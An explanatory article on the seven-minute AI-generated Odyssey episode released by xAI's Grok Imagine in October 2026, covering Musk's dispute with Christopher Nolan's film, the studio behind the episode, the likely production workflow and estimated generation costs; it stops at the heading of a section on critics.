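# The first episode of the Grok Imagine Odyssey, the AI-generated adaptation promised by Elon Musk

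## What xAI released in October 2026

The Grok Imagine *Odyssey* is an AI-generated adaptation of the ancient Greek epic attributed to Homer. So far it consists of one episode, just over seven minutes long, which the Grok Imagine account posted on the social network X on 23 October 2026. Elon Musk owns both X and the company that makes Grok Imagine. In July he had promised a full-length, "historically accurate" film of the poem by the end of the year, in response to Christopher Nolan's film version, which had just opened in cinemas. Viewers mostly ridiculed the episode, as Euronews' *'Pure garbage'* (2026) reported, though some saw it as a step forward for AI video.

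### The post

bdnews24's *Grok drops first seven minutes of AI-generated ‘Odyssey’* (2026) reproduces the very short announcement in full. The announcement presents the video as "Episode 1 of our Odyssey series", offers a full breakdown of how it was done if viewers ask in the comments, and credits a "creative collaboration" with Wonder Studios, an AI film studio, and the director Dev Walker. It credits no other contributors, such as a writer, editor, composer or voice actor.

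There was also no episode count (Quiroz-Gutierrez, 2026, *Elon Musk promised an AI epic to rival Christopher Nolan’s film*) or dates for further episodes (Il Post, 2026, *L'Odissea di Musk non convince nemmeno il suo chatbot*). The post also leaves unclear whether the episodes will make up the full-length film Musk promised or replace it. Musk shared the episode on X, according to Loupia (2026), in *Grok dévoile les 7 premières minutes de son Odyssée*. Neither the company nor Wonder Studios replied to Quiroz-Gutierrez's request for comment.

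Most reports date the release to 23 October and some to 24 October, probably because of time zones. X encodes the time of posting in each post's ID, and this post's ID corresponds to 19:23 UTC on 23 October, when it was mid-afternoon in New York but already 24 October in India, China and Japan. The embedded post and EconoTimes' *Grok Imagine Introduces Seven-Minute AI-Generated Version of ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) both give the date as 23 October.

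### xAI, Grok and some terms from AI video

xAI is Musk's AI company. Quiroz-Gutierrez, writing in Fortune, uses a newer name, SpaceXAI, which ties it to SpaceX, Musk's rocket company; SpaceX now reports AI as a segment of its own business, as EconoTimes noted in October. Il Post kept to "xAI" in the same week, and the older name is still the easier one to recognise.

xAI's best-known product is Grok, a chatbot available inside X. Grok Imagine is the company's tool for generating images and short videos. Headlines tend to credit the film to "Grok", which can be confusing because journalists have also asked the chatbot about the *Odyssey* project.

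xAI opened Grok Imagine to the public in 2025 and last updated it in July 2026, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez, who gives its maximum picture quality as 1080p, the ordinary high-definition standard. A user starts with a prompt: a written description of what should appear, sometimes with images for the model to work from. One run of the model then yields a clip, a single continuous piece of video. The earlier version 1.0 could take text, images and existing video as input and produced clips of up to ten seconds, with dialogue, sound effects and music included, according to *xAI’s Cost-Effective Video Generator*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI. Loupia, writing after the episode came out, speaks of 15-second clips.

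At 15 seconds per clip, a seven-minute episode would take at least 28 clips joined together, and more if the editor discarded any footage. A shot is what the viewer sees between one cut and the next. An editor may use a whole clip as one shot, trim it to a second or two, or take several shots from it. Alexander (2026), in *Musks Odyssee is 7 minuten AI-slop waar Homerus van zou vloeken*, a review on a Belgian film blog, complains that the maker seems not to know that a shot may last longer than three seconds. This is a jibe rather than a measurement, but if shots did average three seconds, the episode would have about 140 of them.

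Each clip comes from a separate run, so Odysseus may not have the same face, beard and cloak in the next one. People, costumes, places and objects all have to stay recognisable from shot to shot, a problem that film-makers who work with these tools call consistency. Much of this happens automatically when filming with a camera, because the same actor returns to the set each day.

An AI-generated film is one whose images come mainly from a model of this kind, no matter who wrote, directed or edited it. The episode has a human director but still fits this definition because, according to Loupia, Walker and Wonder Studios edited it together from images that Grok Imagine generated. "AI slop", which recurs in the reviews, is a hostile term for low-quality AI-generated content.

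### Homer's story and Nolan's film

The *Odyssey* is roughly 2,800 years old and developed through a long history of oral performance by bards, according to the University of Illinois' *How does the film ‘The Odyssey’ compare with Homer’s epic poem?* (2026). It opens ten years after the Greeks have taken Troy. Odysseus, king of the island of Ithaca, has not come home because the nymph Calypso is keeping him on her island. More than a hundred suitors in his house are eating through his stores and pressing his wife, Penelope, to marry one of them. His son, Telemachus, sets out to look for news of him. The gods make Calypso let Odysseus go, and he is shipwrecked among the Phaeacians. He tells them about his voyage from Troy, on which he met the one-eyed Cyclops and the witch Circe, visited the dead, heard the Sirens, and lost all his ships and men. The Phaeacians take him to Ithaca, where he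 enters his house disguised as a beggar, kills the suitors with the help of Telemachus and two loyal servants, and is reunited with Penelope.

Nolan shot his live-action *The Odyssey* (July 2026) entirely on IMAX film, with Matt Damon as Odysseus, Anne Hathaway as Penelope and Tom Holland as Telemachus (Fortune, 2026).

### What happens in the seven minutes

The fullest descriptions of the episode come from reviews, most of them unfavourable. The reviewers agree on the general outline, but the order of the middle scenes is hard to determine from their accounts.

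A narrator with a British accent opens the episode by explaining the backstory, and then one bearded man after another speaks, according to the summary of TechCrunch's review in *Grok发布AI《奥德赛》七分钟短片，外媒称缺乏艺术性* (2026), from the Chinese news portal 凤凰网 (Ifeng). Everyone speaks modern English. Alexander also heard British accents, which varied from scene to scene, among the characters, and noticed that only Odysseus is named.

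The story starts before the Trojan War. Odysseus is getting ready to leave for Troy, and Penelope gives him a small wooden horse meant for their son, Telemachus. Il Post says that Odysseus is trying to stay out of the war and that someone threatens Telemachus, while Alexander mentions a baby on a muddy field. Both are almost certainly describing a legend told by later ancient writers but not by Homer. In the legend, Odysseus pretends to be mad and ploughs his land wildly so that he will not have to fight. A Greek named Palamedes sees through the act and puts the infant Telemachus in front of the plough or, in another version, threatens him with a sword. Odysseus saves the child, which proves him sane, and he has to go to war. Alexander's review also has "Palamedes" among its tags.

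The film then moves between army camps, battles and the sea. Ships with round shields along their rails advance in a row (Alexander counted eighteen), and the Greeks land on the beach at Troy. The men wear brown tunics under a grey sky, and most of the faces are muddy. Back on Ithaca, Telemachus is now a boy learning to fight, and Penelope begins to weave.

Nearly all of this happens before Homer's poem opens, though the poem refers to some of it in passing. In the last book, the ghost of Agamemnon, who led the Greek army, recalls how hard it was to persuade Odysseus to join. The weaving is more prominent in the poem, but it happens in the years after the war, when Penelope tells the suitors that she will choose a husband once she has finished a shroud for her father-in-law, and secretly unpicks her work each night. So Il Post's description of the episode as events from before the Trojan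 War fits the episode's opening better than its end. None of these accounts mentions the Cyclops, Circe or the Sirens. If the series follows the poem, the first episode works as a prologue to it.

### Timeline, July to December 2026

- 17 July: Nolan's film opened in American cinemas, and NPR's *'The Odyssey' is the epic only Christopher Nolan could make* (2026) appeared the same day. The film took more than $260 million worldwide in its opening weekend, according to Fortune.
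- 21 July: Musk made the July promise on X. Raw Story's *'Low odds'* (2026) places it on Tuesday night, American time. The number of the post works out at 02:41 UTC on 22 July, which explains why some reports give the later date.
- 17 August: X opened a contest for scenes from the *Odyssey* made with Grok Imagine, with prizes of $100,000, $50,000 and $25,000, according to Il Post.
- 17 September: TechRadar's *Grok Imagine just awarded $100k to a filmmaker for creating The Odyssey* reported that the film-maker Nem Perez had won the top prize. The rules had asked for three to five minutes of video with at least a minute of dialogue. His film, which has a Cyclops in it, is a separate work from the episode. The full-length version had not appeared by then.
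- 23 October: the Grok Imagine account posted the episode.
- 25 to 28 October: most of the first news reports and reviews came out. By 27 October Nolan's film had grossed $1.79 billion, according to Quiroz-Gutierrez.
- 2 November: TechRadar published an opinion piece, *Elon Musk's answer to Christopher Nolan's Odyssey is 7 minutes of painfully dull AI slop*, which still referred to a single opening episode.
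- 9 November: Caldon (2026), in *A road to nowhere*, a review in the University of Warwick's student newspaper, likewise discussed only the seven-minute film.
- 5 December: no second episode had turned up in news coverage, and neither had any further statement from Musk about the series. His deadline for the full-length film was 26 days away.

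## Musk's case for a "historically accurate" Odyssey against Nolan's film

Musk argued against Nolan's film in short posts on X, many of them one-word replies to other people. News coverage quotes nothing longer from him, so the best guide to his position is often the wording of the posts he agreed with.

### The complaints from January to July 2026

Musk used to admire Nolan. As late as 2024 he called the director "awesome" and praised *Oppenheimer*, according to *Elon Musk's descent into racist absurdity*, an Oligarch Watch newsletter article that is very hostile to Musk.

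Musk's first known complaint came on Saturday 31 January 2026, a date inferred from Davies (2026), *Elon Musk slams Hollywood filmmaker Christopher Nolan over ‘woke casting’*. Lupita Nyong'o, a Kenyan-Mexican actress, was rumoured to be playing Helen of Troy, the beautiful queen over whom the Greeks and Trojans went to war. An X user objected that Helen was "fair skinned, blonde" and that casting which made nonsense of the story's premise insulted its author. Musk replied, "Chris Nolan has lost his integrity." Mouriquand (2026), in *Why is Elon Musk taking aim at Christopher Nolan's casting decisions*, quotes both posts and notes that nobody had yet confirmed Nyong'o's role.

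On 12 May, Nolan confirmed to *Time* that Lupita Nyong'o would play both Helen and Helen's sister, Clytemnestra. Matt Walsh, a conservative commentator, wrote that nobody really thought Nyong'o was the most beautiful woman in the world, and that Nolan knew people would call him racist if he gave the part to a white woman. Musk answered "True". On the same day, he called a joke about Elliot Page, a transgender actor in the film, a "banger", and told someone who planned to rewatch the Brad Pitt film *Troy* that it was "an epic movie". These posts are all in TheWrap's *Elon Musk Questions Lupita Nyong’o’s Beauty in Reignited Crusade Against ‘The Odyssey’* (2026).

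He also began to attribute Nolan's choices to ambition. Hall (2026), in *Elon Musk accuses Christopher Nolan of pandering for awards*, reports that when an X user brought up the diversity requirements for the Academy Awards, Musk agreed and wrote that Nolan "wants the awards". According to the Greek newspaper To Vima (2026), he replied "True" to a post that accused Nolan of racism against Greeks and their heritage, and boosted others that said Nolan was dancing on Homer's grave. Ritman (2026), in *Elon Musk Says Grok Will Make an AI ‘Odyssey’ Film*, quotes another post that called Nolan "an anti-White racist". Ritman dates both this post and the awards remark to March, but other reports place the awards remark in May, so March is probably wrong for both.

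Musk later wrote that Nolan had "desecrated the Odyssey" to become eligible for an Academy Award, and demanded to know who had put "DEI [diversity, equity and inclusion] lies" into the eligibility rules. He is wrong about the rules, which don't require a diverse cast. A Best Picture contender must meet two of four standards, which IBTimes UK's *'DEI Lies': Elon Musk Accuses Oscars of Forcing Diversity* sets out. One covers the cast or the story, another the crew, and the other two cover training schemes and senior staff at the studio or distributor. A company that meets those last two qualifies all its films, whoever appears on screen. Every Best Picture winner in history would have passed, according to a Variety analysis summarised in No Film School's *The Internet is Wrong About the Oscars’ Diversity Rules and 'The Odyssey'*. Nolan had also won the prize in 2024 for *Oppenheimer*, with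 a mostly white cast, as The Daily Beast's *Marvel Director Slams Musk’s ‘Worthless’ Take on ‘The Odyssey’* (2026) points out. Musk could still say that Nolan hoped to please the voters, but that is a guess about his motives that the rules don't support.

On 7 July, as early praise for the film came in, Musk insulted Tom Holland, a British historian who had liked it. Holland shares his name with the actor who plays Telemachus, and Bryant could not tell which of them Musk meant (*Elon Musk Targets 'The Odyssey' Again In Crude Social Post*, 2026).

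### The case at its strongest

The post that Musk answered in January contains the reasonable idea that a director who uses the title and prestige of the *Odyssey* owes something to the poem. If the audience cannot recognise the poem's world, the director might as well have written a new story. The complaint about Greek heritage is also about fairness. Film-makers now often look for actors with the right background when they adapt another people's traditional stories, and Nolan's critics wanted the same for the Greeks, but no Greek actors had major roles.

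Some objections had little to do with race. Hall, writing for Fox News, describes them fairly sympathetically. Critics objected that the characters had American accents and used phrases such as "Let's go" and "Daddy", and that a rapper, Travis Scott, played a Greek bard. The Hollywood Reporter, which was not part of the conservative campaign, joked that everyone sounded as if they came from Ohio.

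Shortly after the film opened, another X user suggested giving the actor and director Mel Gibson $100 million to make an *Odyssey* with "painstakingly historically accurate ships, armor, weapons and casting", and with dialogue taken from the poem and spoken in Homeric Greek. Musk replied that he was "down", which is the clearest sign of what he might mean by accuracy. This standard is demanding, and casting is only one part of it. It is close to the charitable reading in Tom's Guide's *Elon Musk says Grok is making a 'historically accurate' AI Odyssey movie* (2026), which takes "historically accurate" to mean faithful to Homer's descriptions and to the ancient Greek setting, not that the events happened.

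In this argument, AI is a way around Hollywood. Musk has suggested that an AI version could avoid casting disputes by drawing more directly on historical and literary sources, according to The Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk Aims For 'Historically Accurate' AI-Generated Odyssey Movie* (2026). Someone using a video model has no stars to satisfy and can request any face, but that does not settle whether the characters' appearance can be determined from Homer or archaeology.

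Musk applied this argument selectively. Matt Damon and Anne Hathaway are no more Greek than Nyong'o is, but his quoted complaints about the cast were about Nyong'o and Page. He also praised *Troy*, whose star, Brad Pitt, is not Greek either. Nyong'o and Page have less than ten minutes on screen between them, according to *'The Odyssey' Cast Members That Elon Musk Was All Worked Up About* (Italiano, 2026). That does not answer an objection of principle, but it makes it hard to believe that their casting determines how faithful a film of almost three hours is.

 

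The film's treatment of the gods is a more obvious thing for a defender of Homer to complain about. After the release, Walsh called the film "completely disenchanted", with hardly anything supernatural beyond "the odd witch or two", in a post quoted by the New York Times columnist Michelle Goldberg. NPR's critic, in WNYC's *Thrilling but uneven, 'The Odyssey' is a homecoming for Christopher Nolan*, also found the gods largely absent, apart from Zendaya's Athena. This is a large change, because in the poem the gods get Odysseus off Calypso's island. Musk does not mention it in any of his quoted posts. He may not have known about it, since there was no suggestion that he had watched the film, according to a scathing column in The Nightly.

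### The charge of racism, and the replies from Nolan and his cast

Many commentators concluded that "historically accurate" meant white. The News International's *Colman Domingo mocks Elon Musk over 'The Odyssey' ambitions* (2026) reports that the actor joked on *Jimmy Kimmel Live!* that Musk meant "whiter than Christmas at Cracker Barrel". Cracker Barrel is an American restaurant chain with an old-fashioned image. The art magazine Hyperallergic called Musk's version racist in the headline of Lee (2026), *Tell Us, O Muse, of Elon Musk's Racist AI Version*, three months before the first episode came out.

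The best evidence for the charge is Musk's exchange with Walsh. Walsh's post was about whether anyone could find Nyong'o the most beautiful woman in the world, which has nothing to do with fidelity to Homer. IBTimes UK's *Is Elon Musk a Racist?* argues that by answering "True", Musk appeared to endorse both Walsh's judgement of her looks and the theory that Nolan had cast her out of fear. Mouriquand found the racist implications of the January post "glaring", and added that Orson Welles had already cast Eartha Kitt, a Black actress, as Helen in a Paris stage production in 1950.

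Musk himself accused Nolan of racism against white people and Greeks. People can also dislike the casting without sharing Walsh's view of Nyong'o. A writer of Greek heritage in The Spectator Australia (2026), a devotee of Homer, was "incredulous" at the choices but did not find them jarring in the cinema, and thought the film very good, if a little long. The charge of racism therefore fits some of the posts Musk endorsed much better than it fits everyone who objected.

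The complaints about Page also rested partly on a mistake about the role. Page plays Sinon, who in later legend tricks the Trojans into accepting the wooden horse. Many people assumed that Page would play Achilles, the greatest of the Greek warriors, and mocked the actor's build.

Nyong'o told *Elle* that the *Odyssey* was "a mythological story" and that the cast was "representative of the world". She said she would not spend her time thinking of a defence, because the criticism would exist whether or not she engaged with it. IBTimes UK's *Christopher Nolan Reveals Why He Cast Lupita Nyong'o as Helen of Troy* quotes the interview, as well as Nolan saying he was "absolutely desperate for her to do the part".

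Nolan told *Time* that he wanted to imagine "the best version of the ancient past", much as *Interstellar* had imagined a future. He did not claim to be reconstructing history. He also told the magazine that he had cast Scott because rap is analogous to the oral poetry that passed the story down. On 10 July he told the Telegraph that arguments about a film before its release are "always irrelevant" because nobody having them knows what the film is. Gay Express' *Christopher Nolan Dismisses Backlash At Elliot Page’s Casting In The Odyssey* reports the remark and his comparison to the reaction when he took on Batman.

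### The July promise and the Heavy Pulp clip

Musk predicted AI films before he fell out with Nolan. According to Startuppedia, he wrote in October 2025 that Grok would make a movie that was "at least watchable" before the end of 2026, and "really good movies" in 2027. He did not mention Homer or a running time.

Around the start of June 2026, Musk shared an AI-generated trailer for the *Iliad*, Homer's poem about the Trojan War, which the creative studio Heavy Pulp had made with Grok Imagine. Musk asked whether the team wanted to make a full-length film, and Heavy Pulp replied that it was already in (Greek Reporter, 2026). The trailer passed 18.4 million views on X, and xAI used it to promote the new version of its video model. Tomorrow's World Today (2026) praised the trailer for keeping faces the same from shot to shot.

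In July, Musk promised that Grok Imagine would make "a full-length movie of The Odyssey" before the end of the year, one "historically accurate and true to the art of Homer". One popular reply read only "There is a cyclops." Musk's post had more than 161,000 likes when tbreak (2026) recorded it.

Musk attached the promise to another Heavy Pulp video, three minutes long. Its hero, evidently Odysseus, stands on the shore in golden armour while his ships lie at anchor. Ritman describes the cast as all white. Digital Camera World (2026) noticed that Odysseus seemed to be wearing foam earplugs. In Homer's Sirens scene, which the clip may show, the plugs are wax and the crew wear them while Odysseus listens. Some reports credited the clip to Musk or Grok, but xAI supplied only the tool. Heavy Pulp also posted a thread on how it made the video. The October announcement does not credit Heavy Pulp,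 so the studio whose work inspired the promise apparently did not make the episode.

Musk gave few technical details, and xAI had shown no system that could produce a whole feature, as Tom's Guide noted at the time. Grok's rapid growth in video generation still gave his prediction some basis. Grok had no video generation in July 2025, according to The Free Press Journal, and by January 2026 Grok Imagine was producing more than 1.2 billion videos a month. At that pace, a feature by December could seem possible. But those videos were short clips, and a feature would need a few hundred clips that fit together, which is a different task from making many separate ones. Raw Story reported that the Grok chatbot gave the project "low odds", though a chatbot's answer is weak evidence either way.

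### The film Musk set out to answer

Nolan's *Odyssey* reportedly cost $250 million. He shot it in six countries with a cast and crew of thousands, according to *Grok випускає перші сім хвилин своєї «Одіссеї», згенерованої штучним інтелектом* (Сизов, 2026), a Ukrainian version of TechCrunch's article on the episode. The locations included Greece, Italy, Iceland and Scotland.

The film uses visual effects, but Nolan preferred to shoot real things. Goldberg writes that the Cyclops is a 60-foot animatronic puppet, and that Nolan filmed one sequence aboard a wooden ship in a real storm while extras clung to the sides and vomited. She thinks this is why audiences liked the film, since AI has made spectacular images easy to produce and people want something they can believe was there. She also reports that some conservatives found nothing particularly woke about the film after seeing it.

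Reviews were mostly good, though NPR called the film "thrilling but uneven." The casting dispute did not keep audiences away, whatever its effect on the film's reputation. The film made $124.5 million in North America and $264.1 million worldwide in its opening weekend, Nolan's biggest global opening. By late October, the latest date for which the coverage gives a total, it had made $1.79 billion worldwide.

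### How much of the promise Musk had kept by early December

Musk is promising both that AI can make a feature film and that the film will be faithful to Homer. His post does not name Nolan, but its timing and the months of complaints suggest that the film is also meant to rival Nolan's.

The episode meets the demand that dominated Musk's complaints, judging by TechCrunch's reviewer, who remarked drily that all the characters had a skin colour Musk would approve of. But it falls well short of the Gibson proposal, since everyone speaks modern English and most of the scenes are set before the poem begins.

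The episode has hardly been tested as a rival to Nolan's film. It is a free video on a social network, so it has no box office, and at seven minutes it is about one twenty-fifth of the film's length. The reviews can be compared, and those of Nolan's film are far better.

Of Musk's claims, only the one about technology has a deadline, 31 December 2026. By 5 December xAI had released seven minutes of footage, which it called an episode. That is about a thirteenth of a film lasting an hour and a half. xAI may have more footage that it has not shown, and it could still release a finished feature without warning.

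## The makers' case, and how the episode was produced

Musk wanted an AI *Odyssey* as an answer to Nolan. The episode's makers have a different argument for AI films, unrelated to the casting of Helen of Troy. A film with a fleet, a war and a storm at sea normally needs a large studio's money, which very few directors ever get. If a video model can produce the pictures, a small team can tell the same kind of story, with people still deciding what goes into it.

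The makers' case comes from what the founders and investors of Wonder Studios have said about their work in general. Neither the studio nor Dev Walker appears to have defended the episode publicly, so their opinion of how it turned out is unknown.

### Wonder Studios and Dev Walker

Film-maker Justin Hackney and entrepreneur Xavier Collins founded Wonder Studios in 2025. They want it to become the A24 of AI production, according to a Deadline report of May 2026 that Quiroz-Gutierrez cites. A24 is the American company behind *Moonlight* and *Everything Everywhere All at Once*, and has a reputation for distinctive films on modest budgets. Wonder says on its website that it has raised more than $15 million, some of it from unnamed people at AI companies such as OpenAI and Google DeepMind. The $15 million is about 6% of the reported budget of Nolan's film.

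Much of Wonder's early work was for other companies. By November 2025 it had worked for the broadcasters BBC and Sky and made a music video for the singer Lewis Capaldi, in collaboration with Google DeepMind, YouTube and Universal Music Group. *Investment Notes* (2025), in which the venture capital firm Blackbird explains why it put more money into the studio, lists these credits. Wonder also plans to build franchises with people who own existing stories, and to develop stories of its own. It is unclear which kind of project the *Odyssey* is, because Homer's poem is in the public domain and neither Wonder nor xAI has said whether xAI paid for the episode or who will own the series.

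Wonder's anthology series, *Beyond the Loop*, is the best guide to how the studio works with directors. Each of the four episodes had a different maker, according to World Screen's *Wonder Studios Begins AI-Driven Anthology Rollout*. Nik Kleverov and his studio, Native Foreign, made "Memory Maker", for example. Wonder planned to release behind-the-scenes footage with every episode, showing how the creators used AI. The series had passed one and a half million views by November 2025, and Wonder had approved a second season.

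Wonder may have used a similar arrangement for the *Odyssey*, handling production while an outside director made the film, but the credits don't show whether Walker is on Wonder's staff. Quiroz-Gutierrez calls Walker a filmmaker specialising in AI, and the coverage of the episode doesn't mention any of his earlier films by name.

### The argument for small teams

Hackney said of *Beyond the Loop* that AI was changing not just how people make films but "who gets to make them." *Wonder Studios*, a profile by Atomico, another of the company's investors, promises cinematic work "in days instead of months."

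Other AI film-makers go further. Mikhail Kumarov, one of the directors of *Hell Grind*, an AI-generated film by a team of 15, thinks that "the future is one person making a whole film", much as one person can write a novel or draw a manga. He and his colleagues say that they had no equipment to carry, no exhausting days on set and no arguments over the budget. Creative Bloq's *The future is one person making a whole film* reports these claims and asks, "and no people?" A film crew costs money, but it also contributes ideas. A costume designer or an actor may notice something the director has missed, and someone working alone with a model doesn't have that help.

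The claim about speed needs some qualification, because a model that works in seconds doesn't guarantee a film in days. Jacob Adler, a composer, spent more than a year on his AI short *Total Pixel Space* and generated tens of thousands of images for it, according to Fortune (2025). His pace is not typical, since he was pursuing an idea about chance and infinity and enjoyed generating the images for its own sake.

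The *Odyssey* is a good subject for the small-team argument, because hardly anyone can afford to film it conventionally. But the episode is a poor test of whether outsiders can now compete. xAI owns the video model, announced the film from its own account and had Musk share it. An unknown team with the same seven-minute episode would probably have had far fewer viewers, and would have had to pay for every clip.

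Blackbird also argues that if making pictures becomes cheap for everyone, the quality of the story and the ability to gather talent and an audience will matter most. The studio's critics could accept this point. By that standard, the success of the *Odyssey* episode depends on its storytelling, not on how good it looks.

### From script to finished episode

Very little firm information about the production is available beyond the credits and Loupia's account of the editing. The full breakdown offered in the announcement does not seem to have appeared. xAI published similar material in June, when its *Grok Imagine Video 1.5* (2026) gave a behind-the-scenes look at an *Odyssey* trailer that David Thompson of Heavy Pulp had made "entirely with Grok Imagine 1.5".

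For the Wonder episode, the likely process has to be pieced together from what the tool can do and how other people use it.

It is unclear who chose to begin before the war, and apparently to use the legend of Palamedes, or who wrote the narration and the modern English dialogue. It could have been Walker, a colleague at Wonder or a chatbot whose text they revised.

Before making any video, film-makers usually settle what the people and places look like. One Grok Imagine user, writing on The Talent Manager, a website for people who work in television, describes preparing a style sheet for each character and location, then making a still image of every shot, and then animating the stills. xAI's image tool can combine up to five images into a new one, up from three before August, according to xAI's *Release Notes*. So a director can give it approved pictures of Odysseus and a ship, and ask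 for an image of Odysseus standing on that ship.

**Prompts.** For the scene in which Penelope gives Odysseus a toy horse for their son, the model might receive four reference images, showing Penelope, Odysseus, the horse and the room, with a written prompt saying who moves, what they say and what the camera does. xAI's *Video Overview*, documentation from May for the previous model, includes a similar sample prompt, in which a fashion model from one numbered picture walks down a runway wearing a shirt from another. xAI's sample prompts for the newer model are closer to Homer's subject matter, with embers drifting across a battlefield while the crest of a helmet stirs in the wind.

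The director can make the clip of the horse scene in two main ways. One is to send all four reference images straight to the video model, which uses them as guidance but composes the picture itself. The other is to make a still of Penelope holding out the horse, then ask the model to animate it. The second method lets the director check the composition before paying for any video. A still costs 4 cents, while six seconds of video at the highest resolution cost $1.50, so it makes sense to correct mistakes in the still.

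A director can also use text alone. Tech Dev Notes' *xAI Docs* (2026), a log of changes to xAI's documentation, shows that the model then follows the second method, making a still from the text and animating it, but doesn't return the still to the user.

**Choosing between takes.** The same prompt can give a different result each time, so film-makers run it repeatedly and keep the best clip. The *Hell Grind* directors changed their prompts where a conventional director would have asked for another take. This gives them less precise control than directing an actor, who can repeat a line more quietly without changing anything else. Grok Imagine has a mode for editing part of an existing video, but xAI lists it only for the older model, and in May it accepted at most 8.7 seconds of video. With the newer model, a director who likes everything in a clip except Penelope's hand may have to generate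 the whole clip again and risk losing what was good.

Users also invent workarounds. The user who worked on The Talent Manager could only give the model a first frame. When they wanted to control how a shot ended, they supplied the final image as the first frame, asked for the action to run backwards, and reversed the clip in the edit.

**Voices and sound.** Grok Imagine 1.5 generates dialogue, sound effects and background noise together with the picture, so lips and voices should match without an actor. From the end of July, some users could also assign a character one voice to use across clips. By 6 August, xAI had opened its ready-made voices to everyone, but only "trusted partners" could use their own recordings. Wonder may have counted as a trusted partner because it was a credited collaborator.

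If the model invented new voices for some clips, that would explain Alexander's complaint that the accents varied from scene to scene. But the episode's makers could equally have hired actors or used other speech software. An editor would probably have added the narration after joining the clips, because narration normally runs across several shots, and would probably have added the music then too, because it would otherwise break off at each cut.

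Walker and Wonder then had to put the clips in order, trim them and balance the sound, which ordinary editing software can do. The Talent Manager user assembled a film on an iPad and added sound effects and music there.

The makers may also have used models other than Grok Imagine. Wonder is developing StoryEngine, software that combines text, image and video generation, because film-makers complain of having dozens of separate AI tools open at once. Kleverov, who made an episode of *Beyond the Loop*, used Adobe's Firefly and video models from Google and Luma AI for a later short, according to Adobe's *Behind the shorts at the Generative AI Film Festival at MAX 2025* (2025). But the *Odyssey* episode is an advertisement for xAI's Grok Imagine, so its makers had a strong reason to use it for the pictures.

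### What Grok Imagine could do at the time

xAI's last known announcement of an update to its video model before the episode was *Imagine Video 1.5 with References* (2026), on 31 July. Its next full description of the model, *Image & Video Overview*, is dated 13 November, three weeks after the episode's release. Where the two differ, the model could have changed before or after Wonder made the episode.

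| Feature | Latest figure before the episode | 13 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Longest clip | 15 seconds | 15 seconds |
| Highest resolution | 1080p from text or a starting image; 720p with reference images | 1080p from text or a starting image |
| Reference images per clip | 7 | 14 |
| Voices per clip | 3 | 3 |
| Frames the user can fix | First | First, last and some in between |

The 15-second limit in the middle column comes from the May documentation for the previous model, but Loupia gave the same figure in October. A user can make a longer continuous video by asking the model to carry on from the last frame. In May, each extension could add two to ten seconds.

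According to the Tech Dev Notes entry for 1 August, video made with reference images, which help keep a character's face consistent, was limited to 720p, less than half as many pixels as 1080p. To get 1080p, a director had to put the right faces into a still image first and then animate it. News reports gave 1080p as the maximum, but not every shot in the episode necessarily reached it.

Wonder may have had better tools than the public. AI companies often let partners try unreleased models, and a film meant to promote the model would be an obvious occasion to do so. Neither company has said it happened.

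### What the pictures might have cost

xAI charges developers for each second of video that they generate. According to the price page for xAI's *grok-imagine-video-1.5*, a second costs 8 cents at 480p, 14 cents at 720p and 25 cents at 1080p, and each input image adds a cent. These are prices from late November, and the October ones may have been different. Wonder might have paid less, or nothing at all.

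Nobody has published the number of clips generated for the episode, so the following estimate is based on assumptions: the average shot lasts four seconds, one clip in five is usable, each clip runs for six seconds to give the editor something to trim, and the full-length film would last 150 minutes, a little shorter than Nolan's.

| | Seven-minute episode | 150-minute film |
|---|---|---|
| Running time | 420 seconds | 9,000 seconds |
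| Fewest possible clips, at 15 seconds each | 28 | 600 |
| Shots, at 4 seconds each | 105 | 2,250 |
| Clips generated, if one in five is usable | 525 | 11,250 |
| Video generated, at 6 seconds a clip | 3,150 seconds | 67,500 seconds |
| Price at 720p | $441 | $9,450 |
| Price at 1080p | $788 | $16,875 |

A real production would need more than 28 clips, because with only 28, each would have to be usable from the first frame to the last. Shorter shots make only a modest difference to the price. If they lasted three seconds, as Alexander joked, the episode would need 700 clips and cost $1,050 at 1080p. Three reference images for each of the 525 clips would add only about $16.

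The weakest assumption is that one clip in five is usable. A battle with dozens of people could take many more attempts than a close-up of Penelope. If only one clip in fifty were good enough, the episode would cost $7,875 at 1080p and the feature $168,750. Even the feature would cost less than a thousandth of the $250 million reported for Nolan's film.

These sums cover only raw footage. People also have to write prompts, watch the results and decide what to keep. At five minutes a clip, which is another guess, this work would take one person about 44 hours for the episode and about 940 hours, or 23 working weeks, for the feature. Musk's deadline was about 23 weeks away when he made his promise in July. One person starting immediately could barely have finished the clips, with no time left to write or edit the film, but a team of five could have finished them in under five weeks. By this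 estimate, generating enough footage for a feature by December was feasible.

Ten people earning $100,000 a year would cost roughly $417,000 over five months, about 25 times the cost of the feature's clips at 1080p. Wages and clips together would still cost less than 0.2% of Nolan's budget. Actors' voices, music and marketing would add to the total, but the makers are right that AI can greatly reduce the cost of putting ships and armies on screen. Most of the risk for anyone who invests in such a film is that it may not hold an audience for 150 minutes.

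### What "fully AI-made" can mean

Loupia's headline describes the *Odyssey* as 100% AI-generated, while her article credits Walker and Wonder with the editing. The two are consistent if "100%" refers only to the pictures, which probably were all AI-generated. The phrase could also cover the voices and music, which may have been AI-generated too. If it means that software also wrote the script and edited the film, the headline is wrong, assuming Loupia is right about the editing.

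Even within a single clip, it is hard to separate the director's work from the model's. A director might prompt for a muddy Greek camp under a grey sky. The model then generates the details the prompt left out, such as how the tents look, where the light falls and what the men in the background are doing. In a conventional film, people choose most of those details deliberately and can explain their choices afterwards. A director using a model describes the shot in advance and accepts or rejects the result.

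Defenders of AI film-making could compare this to photography. Photographers choose where to stand and which of a hundred pictures to print, and few people now doubt that the photographs are their work, even though they did not design the landscape. A sceptic could answer that someone who describes a painting to an artist and picks the best of five sketches has not painted anything. The sceptic's comparison seems closer for the individual clips, since the model generates the images, but it is much less convincing for the episode as a whole. Directors and editors have always chosen the scenes, put them in order and decided how long each one lasts, and that work does not require a model.

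It is unclear how much of that work people did. xAI's June update lets several software agents generate material for a project at the same time, so some of the routine prompting may have been automated. The script, the rejected clips and a list of the people who worked on the film would help show who did what, but neither Wonder nor xAI appears to have released any of them.

The two partners also have somewhat different interests. xAI sells a video model, so the more of the film the model seems to have made, the better the advertisement. Wonder sells the judgement of film-makers who use such models, so it needs clients to believe that people made the important decisions. If people did, Walker and Wonder can't blame Grok Imagine for the script and the pacing.

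## The critics' case against the episode

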